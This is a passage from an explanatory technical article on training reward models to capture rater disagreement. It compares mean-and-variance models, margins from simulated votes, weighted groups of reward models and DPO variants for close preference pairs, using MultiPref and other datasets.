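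In principle, a model trained on every vote should learn small reward gaps for the kinds of pairs that split people. It may fail partly because the responses in divisive pairs often differ in obvious ways, such as length, and a model that has learned raters' average preference for length will still give those pairs a large gap. If the agreed pairs in the test included pairs that raters agreed were ties, their small gaps would also have pulled the figures below 0.5, because a small gap can reflect indifference as well as conflict.

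### Predicting a spread of scores

The last two rows of the table come from models that predict a distribution. Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model works as follows:

1. For each response, the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. The mean is what raters think on average, and s is how widely their opinions vary.
2. The difference between two responses then also has a bell-shaped distribution. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B and its variance is s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between a rater's opinions of the two.
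3. Fixed intervals turn differences into votes. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above that is a significant preference for A. The intervals for B mirror these.
4. The area under the curve in each interval is the predicted share of raters who give that vote. Training adjusts the means and deviations to bring the predicted shares close to the actual ones.

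Raters who declare a tie presumably judge the two responses alike, so if one of them likes A more than most people do, that rater probably likes B more too. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the correlation ρ to the share of tie votes multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. A higher correlation narrows the distribution of differences, and more of it falls in the tie interval.

Suppose the two responses in each example pair have equal means. For the necklace pair nobody declared a tie, so ρ is 0, and suppose s is 2 for both answers. For the polite replies everybody did, so ρ is 0.5 if the constant is 0.5, and suppose s is 0.3. The predicted votes are then very different:

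| Pair | B significantly | B slightly | Tie | A slightly | A significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necklace answers | 30% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 30% |
| Polite replies | 0% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |

A single-score model would have given both pairs a gap of zero, whereas this model records that raters disagree widely about the first pair and only a little about the second.

A new pair has no votes, and therefore no tie share, so the test uses only the predicted means and deviations. It marks a pair as divisive when the means are close and the deviations are large. The other model in the table predicts how raters would spread their scores from 1 to 5 on a single response, and marks the response as divisive when it gives high probability to both a 1 and a 5.

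Both models did better than guessing and lost little accuracy at predicting individual votes. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best single-score model. An earlier mean-and-variance method that ignored ties and strength had an AUROC of 0.549 and an accuracy of only 53.3%. This suggests that the extra answer options carry useful information, though Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss and added the correlation.

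The scores are still modest. Each test probably contained only 55 to 75 diverging pairs, judging by their share of the full datasets, so the margin of error on an AUROC is around 7 or 8 points. Even if the 0.648 is accurate, it makes a weak filter. If 15% of pairs are divisive and a developer flags the 15% with the highest suspicion scores, roughly 27% of the flagged pairs would be divisive, compared with 15% of a random selection. This estimate assumes that the suspicion scores follow bell curves.

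Zhang and colleagues tried such a filter on WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. They ranked its prompts by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and eight were underspecified. These are plausible sources of disagreement, but it is hard to say how much the ranking helped to find them without a comparison to 50 random prompts.

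A predicted spread also has the same limits as the votes used to train the model. It shows how much raters disagree, but not whether the disagreement is stable or which raters group together.

### Margins from simulated votes

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, went back to the margin loss but based the margin on how evenly a group splits. If k of n votes favour one response,

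m = |k − n/2| / (n/2).

A ten-to-none vote gives a margin of 1, a seven-to-three vote gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0. Collecting ten human votes on each pair in existing datasets would have cost too much, so the researchers asked a language model for ten judgments per pair.

They tested the result on 150 pairs of responses. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response, and the researchers compared these estimates with the reward model's probabilities. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed close to 0.80. The biggest improvement, from 0.47 to 0.66, was on PRISM, but that result is based on only 25 pairs.

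This method only lowers the reward model's confidence, giving contested pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones. When the margin is 0, the loss is the standard one without a margin, and training still raises the score of whichever response the original rater chose. Each response still has a single score, and an even split between raters with firm opposing preferences gets the same margin as an even split among ten raters who chose at random.

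Another weakness is that the ten simulated votes come from one model. They measure how much that model's answers vary, which may have little to do with how much people differ. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of its agreed ones. That judge, at least, was no better than a single-score reward model at identifying pairs on which people would disagree.

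### Several reward models at once

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* preserves opposing views. It trains a small group of reward models and gives each a weight, aiming to make the total weight of the models that prefer A equal the share of raters who prefer A, for every pair. For the necklace pair, one model could favour long answers and another short ones, each with a weight of one half. A developer could then train a separate language model with each reward model and let users choose between them, or show both answers.

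Training adds the models one at a time. The first learns from the vote shares, and each later one learns from the group's remaining errors. The procedure adjusts the weights after each addition. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one winner. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

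An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can beat that benchmark. When raters split 2–2, it can predict 50% and have no error, while a model that must pick a winner is off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. The case for several models is that each one represents a consistent point of view, which a prediction of 50% does not.

Those points of view may not belong to any actual rater. The method doesn't use rater IDs, and the paper acknowledges that many populations can produce the same vote shares. Suppose raters split evenly between long and short answers, and also between formal and casual ones. We can't tell from the shares whether the people who like long answers also like formal ones, so a model in the group might have a combination of tastes that no rater has.

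Ties cause a different problem, because the method assumes that every rater prefers one response and that no model scores two responses equally. The paper reports that an average of 63% of MultiPref raters sided with the majority. Four raters choosing at random would average 69%, so the researchers probably counted each tie as half a vote for each response. The polite replies would then each get 50% of the vote, and the group would need models that disagree about them even though the raters had no preference, so the method can turn indifference into conflict as well as preserve real conflict.

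### Keeping close pairs

Developers who filter preference data usually remove close pairs because they think these pairs add noise. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that the problem is how developers train on them. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When two responses are very similar, DPO can make both of them less likely, including the better one.

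The method applies DPO to pairs with a clear difference. For close pairs, it ignores the rejected response and trains the model to imitate the chosen one. Language models had scored the responses in advance, and a pair counted as close if its scores were less than 0.5 apart. Of about 61,000 pairs, 7,387 were close.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 9.4% with DPO alone to 14.4%. Imitating the close pairs also worked better on this measure than discarding them. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the method did worse than DPO alone. It was also sensitive to the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues counted score differences below 1.5 as close, which covered about half of the data, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training.

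The argument makes sense for near ties. If both polite replies are good, a model loses nothing by imitating either. It makes less sense when raters conflict, and a small average margin doesn't distinguish conflict from a near tie. The necklace votes average zero, so the method would treat that pair as close, pick one answer by some tie-break and teach the model to imitate it. The pair would stay in the data without any record of the disagreement, and the model would learn an answer that half of the raters firmly rejected.

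A developer who has the individual votes can sort response pairs by those votes instead. They can use good responses that raters agree are tied for imitation training, and use pairs on which raters firmly disagree with a method that predicts a spread of rewards or trains several reward models.
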